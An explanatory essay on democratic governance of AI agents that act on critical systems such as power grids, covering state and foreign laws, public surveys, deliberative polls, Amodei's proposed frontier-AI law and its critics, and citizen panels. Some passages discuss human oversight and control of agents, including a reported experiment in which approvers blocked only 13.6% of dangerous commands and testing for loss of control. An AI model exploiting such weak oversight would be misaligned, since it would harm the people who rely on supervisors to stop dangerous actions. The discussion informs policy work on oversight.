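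Laws like Montana's give voluntary frameworks some legal force, so it matters more who was in the room when NIST wrote its framework.

A California bill, SB 833, came much closer to the view that a human must decide every consequential action. It would have required a person to monitor the AI system in real time and approve each action it proposed before it was carried out. The bill covered state agencies that run critical infrastructure, so it would not have applied to a private grid company. The state Senate passed it in 2025, but it did not become law that year.

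In China, central government agencies write the binding rules. The measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 apply to services offered to the public, so they mostly don't cover an agent that a utility builds only for its own control room. The utility still has duties under China's cybersecurity law, which treats power, finance and transport as critical information infrastructure. In Europe, the duty of human oversight will not apply to such systems until December 2027.

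### What people want from agents

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in several regions. About eight in ten preferred an AI system that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this makes it slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. Most participants held the builders of AI, rather than its users or regulators, primarily accountable.

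These survey questions were about agents that act for the person answering, such as an agent that asks someone to approve their own bank transfer. Half a million customers cannot each approve a power cut, so an agent on a grid would ask permission from a shift supervisor whom the customers have never met. The survey does not show whether that would satisfy them.

The survey weakens the case for letting elected politicians decide. Participants trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, and ranked elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom with social media companies. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that Americans of both parties trust independent experts to set limits on AI, while trust in government and industry to regulate it has stalled. But people can distrust politicians and still want laws. Polls cited in Wiblin's *A plan for how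 the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* found that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. About 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

JUST Capital (2025) found that the public and investors expect companies to spend more than 5% of their AI investment on safety, while corporate leaders plan to spend between 1% and 5%.

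### Whether informed discussion changes minds

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to show what people would think about a subject if they had time to learn about it. An ordinary poll usually collects quick answers from people who have thought little about the subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that organisers of a deliberative poll first survey a random sample of citizens. The participants then read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree, and the organisers survey them again.

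Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to AI agents in November 2025, with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries give the direction of opinion without percentages, so they do not show how many people changed their minds.

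The companies that helped organise the forum, including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, build or use agents, though academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance. The timing is a bigger problem. Participants met nine months before Anthropic published its experiment on approval, in which testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They may have accepted risky uses because they thought approval was a much better safeguard than it is. A new forum should give people that result and ask them again.

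An earlier Stanford forum gives some idea of what discussion can change. Stanford University's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033 that answered both surveys but did not deliberate. Stanford University's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that, after the discussions, participants were less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive or that AI will make people feel less lonely. In several countries they also saw more benefits in AI. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, but this is a change in experience, not opinion.

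The best example for critical systems comes from South Korea, where in 2017 the government asked a citizens' panel whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, 36.6% of the panel wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. After weeks of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% voted to resume and 40.5% to stop, and the government accepted the result.

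Among those who already had a view at the outset, 57% had favoured the reactors, so the shift towards them was smaller than it looks. The undecided had mostly split in about the same proportion as everyone else. The process mainly gave the government a clear decision from people who had heard the arguments, which could be worth having even if a quick poll would have picked the same side.

### The dispute over legislation

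In June 2026 Amodei's company proposed, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law for companies that build the most advanced models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, sets out its five parts in detail:

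| Part | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Developers assess a new model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| **Testing and auditing** | Government agencies or licensed organisations test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control; the government can block training, internal use or release |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's |
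| **Speed limit** | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build later ones |
| **Pacing** | An agency sets thresholds of capability and blocks models that pass them without adequate safeguards |

Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Some legislators think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

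According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but a small company can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.4% of the annual revenue of a company that earned $5 billion, but twice the annual revenue of one that earned $10 million.

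This objection depends on which companies the law covers. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, reserves its most expensive duty for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up would not have to pay for it. The same article raises a better objection, that the few organisations able to assess such models could become a bottleneck. Sacks had made a similar point in August, predicting that models would queue as drivers do at a licensing office and that China would win as a result (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

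A deadline for evaluating models would shorten the wait for release but weaken the safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release, but let developers go ahead if CAISI runs out of time. The protection would then depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading laboratories, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster than a new private industry could.

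That might also answer the complaint about independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. An assessor with that much to lose has an incentive to avoid offending its client, however honest its staff are. Funding assessments through a levy on all the developers, and having a public agency assign the assessors, would weaken that incentive.

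Sacks also asks why the companies need a law at all. In a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they lead the field, can slow down whenever they like, and already face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging attack. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so a company can evidently take some action alone. Amodei replies that only a law can bind every company, including those that would rather not slow down, and that regulation should add to liability, not replace it.

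In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about liability but doubts that the audits would have much force. A company could write a report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and a separate one of its own.

Anthropic might profit from the rules, which is a good reason to examine the thresholds and the assessors' pay. But this is not evidence that the tests would miss a dangerous model, and Sacks has offered little evidence that they would.

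Amodei's plan deals with which models companies may build and release, so it would not decide what an agent may do on a power grid. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), comes closer. It would ask NIST for guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, but the organisation would still set the permissions.

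Any of these bills would struggle to get enough votes. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

### Why agreement is hard

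Delegating to an agent often benefits some people and endangers others. Suppose the grid company saves $2 million a year by letting its agent cut power alone, and passes half of that on to 500,000 customers. Each saves $2, but a few hundred who use medical equipment at home bear most of the risk. The other customers could easily outvote them, so majority approval is not enough to make the plan fair.

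Companies and countries also fear falling behind. An AI laboratory that waits 90 days may lose customers to one that doesn't, and rivals that agree to wait together may break competition law. Electricity network companies have less reason to worry, because most have a regional monopoly and would not lose customers by keeping a supervisor in charge of power cuts. It is also unclear what a country would gain over China by letting an agent choose which district loses power.

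The rivalry still makes common rules harder to reach. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, Hot Air reports. In the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in France, and all 193 UN members opened a dialogue on AI in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the United States and China moving further apart. The two countries have since taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay.

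Agents and their effects cross borders. A European utility may run an American model on servers in a third country, under three sets of rules. Electricity crosses borders too. In November 2006, a German operator switched off a power line over the River Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. The disturbance split Europe's grid into three parts and cut off more than 15 million households, some as far away as Spain. The households abroad had no vote in Germany and no dealings with the company. If an agent had made the same decision under rules approved by a German citizens' panel, the panel could not have spoken for those households.

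### Can the public handle it, and in time?

Ordinary people cannot judge a switching plan, as critics of public participation say, but they don't need to. Engineers should judge whether a lock will hold a breaker open, but they have no special authority on whether a care home should lose power before a shopping centre, which is mostly a question about what matters. California already separates the two kinds of question. Its utilities commission determines which kinds of essential customer, such as hospitals, are normally exempt from rotating power cuts, and operators then carry out the cuts.

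The division is imperfect. People may rank the care home first without knowing that it shares a circuit with half the town, so engineers have to explain the consequences of each choice. Whoever writes that explanation can influence the answer. Rival experts should therefore write it together, and the panel should be able to call its own witnesses.

A random sample can also miss the people with most at stake. If one person in 1,000 depends on a ventilator at home, a panel of 503 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. The organisers would have to invite such people separately, along with repair crews. They should be able to argue their case and perhaps veto risks to their own lives, but giving them extra votes on everything else would make the panel less representative.

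The objection about speed is harder to answer. The Korean process took about three months, and an agent's supplier may replace its model three times in that period, so asking citizens to approve a particular model would be pointless. They should decide the things that stay the same when the model changes: who loses power last, how long a cut may continue without a person's approval, and what compensation the company owes for a mistake. The agent or the supervisor can then apply those priorities within seconds. A regulator would need authority to suspend the agent in the meantime if something went wrong.

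Some researchers hope to speed up deliberation with AI. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where each user's agent learns their views in an interview, then joins discussions when they are absent. Users can inspect and correct the result. This could let far more people take part, but users who rarely check would be handing another decision to an agent.

Replacing citizens entirely with AI simulations has worked badly so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on the Korean reactor poll. For each AI model, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real participants' survey records and matched them to the panel by sex, age and initial opinion. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated for three rounds. They did not reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or its later changes, and debating did not consistently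 bring them closer to the panel than answering without debate. A grid company could not honestly claim public consent based on such a simulation.

### When a procedure has earned acceptance

A company can consult a panel and then do what it had already planned, so the consultation alone is little evidence that the panel has influence. The company should publish its draft rules beforehand and afterwards explain why it rejected each recommendation that it did not adopt. If the panel never changes a rule that would have saved the company money, the panel probably has no influence.

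The result should also be repeatable. A regulator could put the same question to two separate panels of 200 people, with different moderators and with briefings written by different people. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than ten percentage points between the panels. A larger gap would suggest that the organisers had shaped the answer, and the regulator should not rely on either panel until it knew why.

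The hardest test of the panel's rules comes after a power cut, when some people have lost out under them. Those people will be angry whoever wrote the rules, so researchers should compare them with people who lost power for a similar time in a region where the company wrote the rules alone. They should ask both groups whether this was a fair way to decide whose power to cut. If half of the second group thought so, about 390 households in each region would be enough to detect a rise to 60% under the panel's rules. The researchers should report the answers of people with medical equipment separately, because a high average could hide that they had rejected the procedure. If people cut off under the panel's rules were no more willing to accept them than the other group was to accept the company's, the panel would have added months of delay without making the decision more legitimate in their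 eyes.
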